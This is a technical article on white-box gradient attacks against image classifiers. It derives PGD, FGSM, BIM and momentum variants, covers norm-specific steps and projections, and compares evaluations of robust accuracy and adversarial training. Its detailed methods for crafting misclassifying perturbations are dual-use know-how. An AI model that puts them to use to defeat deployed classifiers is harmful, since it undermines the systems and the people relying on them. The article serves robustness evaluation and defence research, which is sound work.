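# Projected gradient attacks on neural networks and why their variants behave alike

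## What problem does a white-box gradient attack solve?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a change too faint for people to notice can make an image classifier label a photograph "ostrich" when it had labelled it correctly before. Random noise of the same size rarely does this. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) distorted handwritten digits with so much noise that people could hardly read them, and the network still classified about half of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, calculated for the particular network, made it misclassify every digit.

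The calculation usually relies on a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the network's error measure rises as each part of the input changes. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats small gradient steps and keeps the total change within a fixed limit. Many other named attacks are similar to PGD. Nearly all of them are designed to solve one of two optimisation problems, which are different ways of stating the same task.

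### The gradient with respect to the input

An image classifier takes in pixel brightnesses, here scaled from 0 to 1, and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k). Training usually measures error with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where y is the true class. The loss is near zero when the network gives the true class a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero.

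Take an image of four grey pixels, x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.4), whose true class is "cat", and a one-layer network with three classes:

z_cat = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₃
z_dog = x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄
z_ship = −x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄

The logits are 2.1, 1.7 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11 and a loss of 0.63. The network classifies the input correctly, but by a small margin.

Training differentiates this loss with respect to the weights, which gives twelve numbers here, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss while the image stays fixed. An attack instead keeps the weights fixed, differentiates with respect to the four pixels, and changes them to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients efficiently, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out. For the cat, the input gradient is (−0.57, 0.14, 0.93, −0.14), so brightening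 the third pixel raises the loss fastest. Suppose the attacker raises each pixel with a positive gradient entry by 0.1 and lowers each pixel with a negative one by 0.1 (the next section derives this choice). The image becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.3) and the logits become 1.9, 2.0 and 0.3, so the loss rises to 0.84 and the network classifies the image as "dog".

### What white-box access assumes

Computing that gradient requires the network's weights. A white-box attack assumes the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can differentiate through it. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and white-box attackers have the most knowledge.

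Few real attackers have white-box access, but evaluators assume it anyway. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) justifies this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A defender may keep something small and replaceable secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but has to assume that the method itself will leak. Also, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers, but not the reverse.

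Attacks are much stronger when computed on the target network itself than when transferred from another network. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested a hardened network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered images correctly. Seven PGD steps computed on the network itself cut this to 50.0%. The same seven steps cut it only to 64.2% when computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when computed on an ordinarily trained copy. But a white-box attacker is the worst case only if the attack makes good use of the access. Some defences make the gradients useless, and a gradient attack can then do worse than blind search.

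### Maximising the loss within a budget

The first of the two problems fixes how much the attacker may change and asks for the most damage:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

θ stands for the network's parameters, which stay fixed, and d is the number of pixel values, four for the cat and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. The attacker chooses only the perturbation δ, which gives the change to each pixel value. ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of δ in some norm, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice for images, the size of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so a budget of 0.1 lets each pixel value change by up to 0.1. The set of all perturbations within budget is called the norm ball. The last condition keeps the result a real image. For example, the cat's first pixel is 0.9, so it can brighten by at most 0.1 whatever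 the budget.

The norm ball approximates a loosely defined set, the changes that do not alter what the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because 8-bit images discard them. Researchers often use budgets several times larger, such as 8/255, on the grounds that people fail to notice changes of that size. Attackers outside the laboratory need not stay within any such limit. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defend it because it defines the problem precisely and because a network that fails in this setting will almost certainly fail under looser rules.

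The attacker wants the network to make an error, and L is a surrogate for that goal. Error is either present or absent, so as a function of the pixels it is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists and gives no direction to move in. Attackers therefore increase a differentiable loss instead, by default the same cross-entropy used in training.

The loss is an imperfect substitute for misclassification when there are more than two classes. If the network errs, some wrong class is at least as probable as the right one, so p_y is at most 1/2 and the loss is at least log 2, about 0.69. If the loss exceeds log K, where K is the number of classes, then p_y is below 1/K and some other class must be more probable. With two classes these thresholds coincide and the loss determines whether the network is wrong, but with ten classes a loss between 0.69 and 2.30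 is compatible with either a right or a wrong prediction.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample inside that band. For example, with ten classes, suppose that at one point in the norm ball the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The network is still right there, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. At another point the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who can reach both points and maximises cross-entropy will pick the first and report failure.

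This shows that a perfect maximiser can miss an adversarial example, but not how often. Xia, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, found signs that this happens in practice. They ran PGD on a hardened CIFAR-10 network and compared the attempts that fooled it with those that did not. Some failed attempts raised the loss at least as much as the successful ones. In the ten failures with the largest rise, the probability was spread over many classes, and no wrong class became the most probable. The usual remedy is a loss based on the gap between the true class's logit and the highest wrong-class logit. Robey and colleagues prove that maximising this loss exactly is equivalent to the original goal.

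The attack described so far is untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class t by minimising L(θ, x + δ, t) under the same constraints. For the cat, a budget of 0.1 is enough for an untargeted attack, which produces "dog", but a targeted attack aiming for "ship" needs just over 0.2. In principle the untargeted goal is always easier, since any targeted success is also an untargeted one. But Carlini and colleagues note that running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn sometimes finds errors that a single untargeted run misses, because lowering the true class's score and raising a rival's are different searches.

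### Minimising the size of the perturbation

The second problem fixes the error and asks for the smallest change that causes it:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ over δ, subject to argmax_j z_j(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^d.

We can solve this by hand for the cat. The gap between the "cat" and "dog" logits is 0.4. Moving all four pixels by an amount s in the most harmful directions shrinks this gap by 5s, so the two classes tie at s = 0.08. An attack can therefore cause an error once its ℓ∞ budget exceeds 0.08, but not below that.

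We write d*(x) for this smallest distance. The two problems are linked because an error exists within budget ε exactly when d*(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the network gets right under every perturbation within the budget, so it equals the share of inputs with d*(x) > ε. For example, if five images have smallest distances of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.30, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 0.04, 60% at 0.06, 40% at 0.1 and zero at 0.30. Solving the fixed-budget problem exactly at every ε would give the same curve of robust accuracy against ε, provided the objective is the error itself or a loss that is faithful to it. Maximising cross-entropy exactly could leave the curve too high, for the reason in Robey's example.

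In practice, the two kinds of attack differ in how much computation they need. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, prefer minimum-norm attacks because a single run yields accuracy at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each ε or a search over ε for each image. Their method is a PGD attack whose norm ball grows while the network classifies the image correctly and shrinks once it misclassifies it, which shows how similar the two problems are.

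*Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, disagrees. It argues that a serious attacker will use the whole budget to produce a confident error, and that smallest perturbations support claims only about an average level of change. This is a fair objection to reporting only a mean distance, but a much weaker one to reporting the full curve, which is the same by either method. The fixed-budget attack does add confidence in the wrong class, which matters when the attacker wants to use the image against another network.

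The whole curve is useful because the ranking of networks can change with the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) re-ranked published defences at budgets other than the customary one. Seventeen CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under the ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length).

### From finding errors to training against them

The minimum-norm problem came first. Szegedy and colleagues posed it in 2013 in targeted form, with the ℓ2 norm and the same limits on pixel values. They could not solve it directly, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss for the target class, and searched for the weight that gave the smallest successful perturbation. The method was slow, but it worked on every network and image they tried. They also mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a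 small digit classifier. Its error on ordinary test digits was below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without them.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues fixed an ℓ∞ budget for the perturbation instead of minimising its size. They treated the loss as linear in the pixels and took one step, which was fast enough to generate adversarial examples throughout training. On handwritten digits, training against this attack reduced the error rate it caused from 89.4% to 17.9%. Work on minimum-norm attacks also continued. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner returned to Szegedy's formulation and broke defensive distillation, a prominent defence at the time.

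Mądry and colleagues then put attack and defence into one expression in 2017:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations, typically a norm ball, and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack. The outer minimisation is training, using the loss at the worst allowed perturbation instead of the loss at the original image. Mądry and colleagues trace this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1940s. It is appealing because it defines the goal of a defence without naming any attack. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, then no perturbation in S can fool the network on it.

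Adversarial training tries to lower the worst-case loss in practice. For each batch of images, one runs an attack against the current weights, replaces the images with the perturbed versions, and takes an ordinary training step on those. The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this step lowers the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for smooth functions the weight gradient taken at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, so one need not differentiate through the attack. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because they have kinks and the attack finds the worst perturbation only approximately. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiment instead, and the adversarial loss fell steadily in their runs.

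### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

The guarantee in the min-max problem concerns the true inner maximum, which no attack is sure to find because the loss of a deep network has many local peaks over thousands of dimensions. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust at that image, but if the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist that the search did not reach. The share of images that survive an attack is therefore at least the true robust accuracy. Likewise, the distance found by a minimum-norm attack is at least d*(x).

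An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack, so results from several attacks should be combined image by image instead of averaged over attacks. Adding an attack can therefore never raise the combined robust accuracy. A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists near a given input. As of 2019, according to Carlini and colleagues, such proofs covered far smaller perturbations than the best unproven defences appeared to withstand.

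The gap can be large. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) re-tested several published defences with a search that estimates slopes from the network's outputs instead of computing gradients. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence that had scored 75% in its original evaluation, fell below 10%. A denoising defence on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to zero. The networks had been about this vulnerable all along, but the original attacks were poor at finding the errors.

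Accuracy under attack has fallen far less for the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues. Their digit classifier scored 93.2% against a single run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random starting points. The best evaluation that Pintor and colleagues cited in 2021 put it at 88.0%. For the CIFAR-10 network, they list a drop from 44.7% to 44.0%. These small drops give some reason to think PGD comes close to the true maximum on networks of this kind, though similar attacks could also agree with one another if they all missed something.

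Current scores are also upper bounds on robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 hardened CIFAR-10 networks from the RobustBench leaderboard at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The most robust network classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Its true robust accuracy on those images is therefore at most 75.28%.

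## How does the norm determine the direction of each step?

How far to move each pixel depends on both the gradient and the norm used for the budget. For the same gradient, the best small change under one norm moves every pixel by the same amount, while under another it moves only one pixel.

To find the best change, an attack approximates the loss near the current input by a linear function. If g is the gradient at x, then for small δ

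L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ,

where gᵀδ is the sum of the products g_i·δ_i. Only the second term depends on δ, so the attacker solves

maximise gᵀδ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The solution is the steepest ascent step for that norm.

### The best step under each norm

Take p greater than 1 and let q be the number for which 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then

gᵀδ ≤ Σ |g_i|·|δ_i| ≤ ‖g‖_q · ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε‖g‖_q.

The middle inequality is Hölder's, a standard result about sums of products. To reach the upper limit, the attacker has to turn all three inequalities into equalities. The first becomes an equality if every δ_i has the same sign as g_i, the second if |δ_i|^p is proportional to |g_i|^q, and the third if the perturbation uses the whole budget. Together these conditions give

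δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) used this general solution early on, and *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) proves it by Hölder's inequality. The three common norms are special or limiting cases:

- Under ℓ2, q is 2 and the exponent is 1, so the step is ε·g/‖g‖₂, the gradient rescaled to length ε.
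- Under ℓ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is 0. The sizes of the gradient entries drop out and the step is ε·sign(g).
- Under ℓ1, q grows without limit. Each ratio |g_i|/‖g‖_q is then raised to an ever higher power, which drives it to zero unless g_i is the largest entry. The whole budget goes on that one pixel. If several entries tie for largest, the attacker can split the budget among them in any way.

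An ℓ∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. An ℓ1 budget is shared across pixels, so the attacker uses it where each unit of change raises the loss most. An ℓ2 budget is also shared, but each further unit of change to a pixel uses more of the budget than the last, so the attacker does better by spreading the change across pixels in proportion to the gradient.

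The largest possible gain is ε‖g‖_q, where ‖g‖_q is the dual norm of the gradient, meaning the largest first-order gain from a perturbation of size one. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other, and ℓ2 is its own dual. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) and *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) also use this duality to derive optimisers for training networks.

Here are the three steps for a gradient g = (4, −2, 1, −1) and a budget of 0.1:

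| Norm of the budget | Best step | Step for this g | Gain formula | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.8 |
| ℓ2 | ε·g/‖g‖₂ | (0.085, −0.043, 0.021, −0.021) | ε‖g‖₂ | 0.469 |
| ℓ1 | all of ε on the largest entry | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.4 |

A budget of 0.1 permits much more total change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1, so the gains cannot be used to rank the norms by danger. A fair comparison is between two steps under the same budget. If an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget moves along the gradient itself, the largest entry reaches the limit first, which gives the perturbation (0.1, −0.05, 0.025, −0.025) and a gain of only 0.55. That is 31% less than the gain from the sign step, because three of the four pixels change by at most half of what the budget allows.

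All these gains are calculated from the linear approximation. For the cat from the previous section, the absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 1.79, so a sign step with a budget of 0.1 should raise the loss by 0.179. The actual rise is 0.209. With a budget of 0.01, the predicted rise is 0.0179 and the actual rise is 0.0182, so a budget ten times smaller makes the error about a hundred times smaller. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that, in general, the sign step under ℓ∞ and the rescaled gradient under ℓ2 come within order ε² of the true maximum. This result gives little information about the size of the error at a particular budget on a deep network, which is why attacks usually take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

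### How far the sign step departs from the gradient

The sign step treats a gradient entry of 4 and an entry of 1 alike, and several papers regard this as a defect. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) measures the departure by the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g). If no entry is zero and there are d entries, then

cos = ‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂).

For g = (4, −2, 1, −1), the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is 8/(2 × 4.69) = 0.853, so the angle is about 31 degrees. If the gradient has many entries and they behave like independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the cosine is close to √(2/π), or about 0.80. The entries of real gradients may not be normally distributed, and the cosine is lower when a few pixels dominate the gradient.

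*Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) objects that the sign function allows only eight directions in two dimensions. *Sampling-based Fast Gradient Rescaling Method for Highly Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2023) gives the example of a gradient (0.8, 10⁻⁸), whose sign is (1, 1). The second pixel has almost no effect on the loss, but the sign step changes both pixels by the same amount.

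This criticism is mistaken for a single ℓ∞ step. An ℓ∞ constraint limits each pixel separately, so moving the second pixel doesn't reduce how far the first can move, and the sign step achieves the best possible gain. The angle to the gradient matters when the constraint is on Euclidean length. The cosine is then exactly the fraction of the best possible gain that the sign direction achieves, so the sign direction loses about 15% in the small example and 20% in the Gaussian one. Using the gradient direction under an ℓ∞ constraint loses more. With 3,072 Gaussian entries, the number in a CIFAR-10 picture, the largest is typically about 3.7 times the standard deviation. Shrinking the gradient until that entry fits the ℓ∞ ball leaves only about a third of the sign step's gain.

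The objection is stronger for steps of realistic length. A pixel whose gradient is nearly zero may have a gradient of the opposite sign a short distance away, and then a full move in the original direction lowers the loss. The linear approximation does not capture this change of sign. Experiments are needed to determine whether it matters in practice.

A cosine of 0.80 is very high in a space of 3,072 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the gradient, positive or negative. This is also why random noise is so much weaker than a calculated perturbation. If every pixel moves by ε up or down at random, the first-order change in the loss averages zero and typically has a size of about ε‖g‖₂. The sign step also moves every pixel by ε, but it increases the loss by ε‖g‖₁ to first order, which is about 44 times as much for the Gaussian gradient.

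### Repeating the step inside the norm ball

An iterated attack takes steps of size α, usually well below ε, and has to return to the norm ball whenever a step leaves it. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the general procedure as

δ_new = P(δ + v),

where v is the steepest ascent step of size α, computed from the gradient at x + δ, and P is the projection, which replaces a point outside the ball by the nearest point inside it in Euclidean distance. The norm in the step and the norm of the ball could differ in principle, but attackers normally use the same one for both. For CIFAR-10 networks, Maini and colleagues trained against an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.03, α = 0.003 and 40 steps. A pixel could therefore travel four times the radius of the ball, enough to cross from one side to the other and back.

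For ℓ∞ the projection limits each entry separately:

P(δ)_i = min(max(δ_i, −ε), ε).

This is called clipping. It gives the nearest point because the squared Euclidean distance is a sum over pixels, and one can minimise each term on its own. For ℓ2 the nearest point lies on the straight line back to the centre, so the projection shrinks the whole perturbation:

P(δ) = ε·δ / max(ε, ‖δ‖₂).

Suppose a step leads to δ = (0.12, −0.10, 0.06, −0.04) with a budget of 0.1. The ℓ∞ projection changes only the first entry and returns (0.10, −0.10, 0.06, −0.04). The ℓ2 length of δ is 0.172, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies every entry by 0.58 and returns (0.070, −0.058, 0.035, −0.023). *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) points out that the ℓ1 projection has no such one-line formula, so it needs a separate procedure.

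Pixels also have to stay between 0 and 1. Under ℓ∞ this adds no difficulty, since the ε bound and the pixel range both limit each pixel separately. The attacker clips each δ_i to the range from max(−ε, −x_i) to min(ε, 1 − x_i), which is the exact projection onto the set of allowed perturbations.

Under ℓ2, a common shortcut is to project onto the ball first and then clip the pixels. The result always satisfies both constraints, because clipping can only bring a pixel closer to its original value, but it need not be the nearest allowed point. Take two pixels with values 0.95 and 0.5, a budget of 0.1 and a proposed perturbation of (0.2, 0.1). Projecting and then clipping gives (0.05, 0.045), while the nearest allowed perturbation is (0.05, 0.087), so the shortcut changes the second pixel by only about half as much as it could.

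Among all perturbations that stay within the ℓ∞ budget and differ from the current one by at most α in any pixel, the clipped sign step has the highest linear gain, because it moves each pixel as far as both limits allow. The ℓ2 procedure takes a rescaled gradient step and shrinks the result to fit the budget. This raises the loss for small steps, but it does not generally reach the point with the highest linear gain within both limits.

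Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) offers a further justification for repeated sign steps. If the gradient does not change too abruptly over a short ℓ∞ distance, the linear approximation minus a penalty proportional to the squared ℓ∞ step length is a lower bound on the loss. A clipped sign step of the right length maximises this bound, so repeating it never lowers the loss. Cevher states the argument for smooth concave functions and notes that it needs more work for attacks. The loss of a deep network is generally neither smooth nor concave, and attackers mostly fix α in advance instead of calculating it, so the argument makes the method plausible but does not guarantee that it works.

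### Why attackers do not simply use the raw gradient

In optimisation theory, a "projected gradient" method adds α·g and then projects, with no sign function. Cevher remarks that the attack literature misuses the name, since practitioners take a series of clipped sign steps under ℓ∞.

One reason to avoid the raw gradient is its size. For the cross-entropy loss, the input gradient is a weighted sum over the wrong classes:

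g = Σ_{j≠y} p_j · (∇z_j − ∇z_y).

The weights p_j add up to 1 − p_y. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, they add up to 0.0001 and the gradient is tiny, even if the network is vulnerable a short distance away. Maini and colleagues prefer steepest ascent steps because gradients at the original image are small. Taking the sign of the gradient, or dividing it by its ℓ2 norm, removes its overall scale. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes the sign step as a projected gradient step in which each pixel has its own step size, the inverse of the absolute value of its current gradient.

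An attacker can also compensate for the gradient's small scale by making α very large, and clipping then brings the raw gradient step close to the sign step. Cevher shows that the two coincide for a single step from δ = 0 if α·|g_i| exceeds ε for every pixel. With the gradient (4, −2, 1, −1) and ε = 0.1, for example, no pixel needs clipping at α = 0.025, and the gain is 0.55, the value for the pure gradient direction. At α = 0.05 the first two pixels reach the limit and the gain is 0.7. At α = 0.1 all four reach it and the gain is 0.8, the same as for the sign step.

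Choosing α is harder for later steps because the same value applies to every pixel. If α is large enough to move pixels with small gradients, a pixel with a large gradient can jump from one side of its range to the other whenever its gradient changes sign. If α is small enough to prevent this, many pixels hardly move. A signed step moves each pixel by at most α, which avoids the problem.

### Testing signs against raw gradients

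*Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compares three update rules under an ℓ∞ budget. The first is ordinary PGD, which uses the sign of the gradient. The second drops the sign function but still clips the perturbation after every step. The third, called raw gradient descent (RGD), carries an unclipped hidden perturbation from step to step. At each step, it computes the gradient at a clipped copy of the hidden perturbation and adds that raw gradient to the unclipped original. It clips the final perturbation only for output.

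In one comparison, each update rule ran for seven steps on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with ε = 8/255, with the step size tuned separately for each rule. The signed attack used step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε. The raw gradients were so small that the search for their step size α ran from 1 to at least 30,000.

| Update rule | Robust accuracy after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 7 steps | Pixels on the boundary after 7 steps |
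|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradients, clipped every step | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradients, unclipped hidden variable | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

After seven steps, dropping the signs makes the attack 1.35 percentage points less successful. With the hidden variable, dropping them instead makes it 0.31 points more successful, a difference of 31 images in the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set.

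The first column does not refute the derivation above, even though both raw rules beat the signs after one step. The optimal single step starts at the original image and moves every pixel by the full budget of 0.0314, but the signed attack started from a random point in the ball, and its first step moved the average pixel by 0.0167, about half the budget. The raw rules started from the original image, so they had no random noise to undo. The starting point made little difference by the seventh step, when the signed attack left 43.27% with a zero start and 43.2% with a random start.

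Yang and colleagues attribute the success of signed gradients to larger changes at each step, which move more pixels to the boundary. They support this with a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, but the theorem gives only an upper limit on the gain from a step. It rules out a large gain from a small change but doesn't guarantee one from a large change. Their measurements only partly fit the explanation. The signed attack moved pixels further than the clipped raw attack in the first three steps, but less far from the fourth step on. The hidden-variable attack also beat the signed attack, even though it put fewer pixels on the boundary.

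Clipping explains the results better. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the raw steps for one pixel are +0.3, +0.3 and −0.2. An attack that clips after every step moves the pixel to 0.1, leaves it there, and then moves it to −0.1. The last step determines the pixel's final sign, although the first two steps were larger and both had the opposite sign. The hidden variable adds up the gradients over all the steps, so it goes to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4, and the clipped pixel stays at 0.1. The pixel changes sign only when the sum does. This fits the late movements that Yang and colleagues recorded. In the seventh step, the average pixel moved by 0.0048 under the clipped raw rule, 0.0032 under signs and 0.0017 with the hidden variable, as one would expect if the clipped raw rule kept moving some pixels back and forth.

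A larger budget widens the gaps between the rules. On four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, attacks using clipped raw gradients left accuracy 0.05 to 1.34 points higher than attacks using signs at ε = 8/255, and 0.30 to 4.92 points higher at 16/255. The largest difference was on a ResNet-18, whose accuracy was 14.19% against signs, 19.11% against clipped raw gradients and 13.37% against the hidden variable. At 4/255, the three rules gave about the same accuracy on the one network tested.

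Clipped raw gradients sometimes produce a stronger attack than gradient signs. They did so in 4 of the 19 comparisons that Yang and colleagues report across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by up to 0.44 points. The hidden-variable attack matched or beat signs in all 19, by at most 1.15 points.

The advantage of the hidden variable shrinks with more steps. At ε = 16/255, Yang and colleagues found that attacks using gradient signs nearly matched those using the hidden variable between 5 and 20 steps, while attacks using clipped raw gradients remained weaker. They also replaced the first two steps of a 100-step PGD variant from AutoAttack with raw-gradient steps. Across eleven networks, this lowered the final robust accuracy by at most 0.33 points, with no change on one network.

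*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) is roughly right that taking the sign "does not matter much" in high dimensions, provided the attack has enough steps and handles clipping well. At a large budget, naively replacing the sign step can still make the attack several points weaker. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey, reports that RGD "consistently outperforms PGD", which is fair about which attack is stronger but doesn't indicate how small the difference is. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) matches the measurements more closely, describing sign-free attacks as often comparable to signed ones once they run for long enough.

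Yang and colleagues report much larger benefits when RGD generates the examples for adversarial training. With five attack steps, a ResNet trained on RGD examples kept 44.67% accuracy under a ten-step PGD test, against 29.32% for one trained on PGD examples. Attacks of such similar strength seem unlikely to produce a 15-point gap. The PGD-trained network also did much worse than the 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 50.0% under seven steps. The architectures differ, but a badly tuned baseline seems likely to explain part of the gap.

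The sizes of the gradient entries may matter more when the attacker computes a perturbation on one network and uses it against another. In a CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, sign steps fooled the source network 98.8% of the time and RGD 98.2%. When the same perturbations were used on a separate, ordinarily trained DenseNet, those from sign steps fooled it 65.7% of the time and those from RGD 79.7%.

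## How do the named attacks differ from one another?

Most named attacks combine the gradient step and the projection described above with small changes of their own. Reviews tend to present them separately all the same. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), for instance, has one section for a single-step attack, another for the repeated version and a third for the repeated version aimed at a particular class. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, note that white-box attacks differ mainly in their loss and their optimisation procedure. They add that attackers limit the size of the perturbation either through a penalty in the loss or through a projection. If we split the optimisation procedure into a starting point, a direction and a step size, one loop with five choices describes nearly all of these attacks:

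```
δ ← starting point
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
    v ← direction computed from g
    δ ← δ + α·v
    δ ← enforce the constraints on δ
return the best δ found along the way
```

The five choices are the loss, the starting point, the direction v, the step size α and the way of enforcing the constraints. Among the perturbations δ that fool the network, the best is the one with the most favourable loss for a fixed-budget attack and the smallest one for a minimum-norm attack.

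The last line of the loop is easy to get wrong. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) compared a similar loop of their own with published code. They found that the PGD implementations in four popular Python libraries returned the last point of the search, even if that point failed and an earlier one had succeeded. This error makes a network look more robust than it is, whichever attack one runs.

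### One step, many steps and a random start

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step, δ = ε·sign(g), from the original image. The perturbation cannot exceed the budget, so the attacker only has to clip the pixels to their valid range.

Further steps would not strengthen an attack on a two-class linear classifier, because the gradient has the same signs at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%, and no other ℓ∞ attack with that budget could have done better. In a deep network, however, the signs can change as the attack moves the input.

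Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step with a small α and clipped after each one:

δ_new = clip(δ + α·sign(g)).

Kurakin and colleagues called this the basic iterative method (BIM), and other papers call it I-FGSM. On the 0–255 brightness scale, they moved each pixel by 1 per step and took either ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. A budget of ε = 8 gets 10 steps, which is enough for a pixel to reach its limit but leaves little room for a change of direction. They also introduced an "iterative least-likely class" method, which is BIM with a loss that favors the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

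PGD, as Mądry and colleagues standardized it, uses the same update as BIM but starts from a point drawn uniformly from the norm ball. They describe repeated FGSM as essentially PGD, and Yu and colleagues note that some papers also call BIM PGD. Because of the random start, restarting PGD on the same image starts a new search from a different point, whereas restarting BIM repeats the first run. In a single run, the random start may make little difference, as in the seven-step test by Yang and colleagues.

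An attack's step size can matter more than its name. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, point out that an attacker who starts at the original image can set α = ε/T and skip the clipping to the ball, since T steps of that length never add up to more than ε. With that step size, though, a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient never changes sign. If T is 10 and a pixel moves down for two steps and up for eight, it ends at 0.6ε. With α = ε/4 and clipping, the same ten signs take the pixel down to −0.5ε and then up to ε, yet both runs are called BIM. With PGD the attacker has to clip, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* notes, because the random start has already used part of the allowed perturbation and nothing restricts the step size.

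### Momentum and averaging

MI-FGSM, the attack that Dong and colleagues proposed, changes the direction. It keeps a running sum m of past gradients and takes the sign of that sum:

m_new = μ·m + g/‖g‖₁
δ_new = δ + α·sign(m_new).

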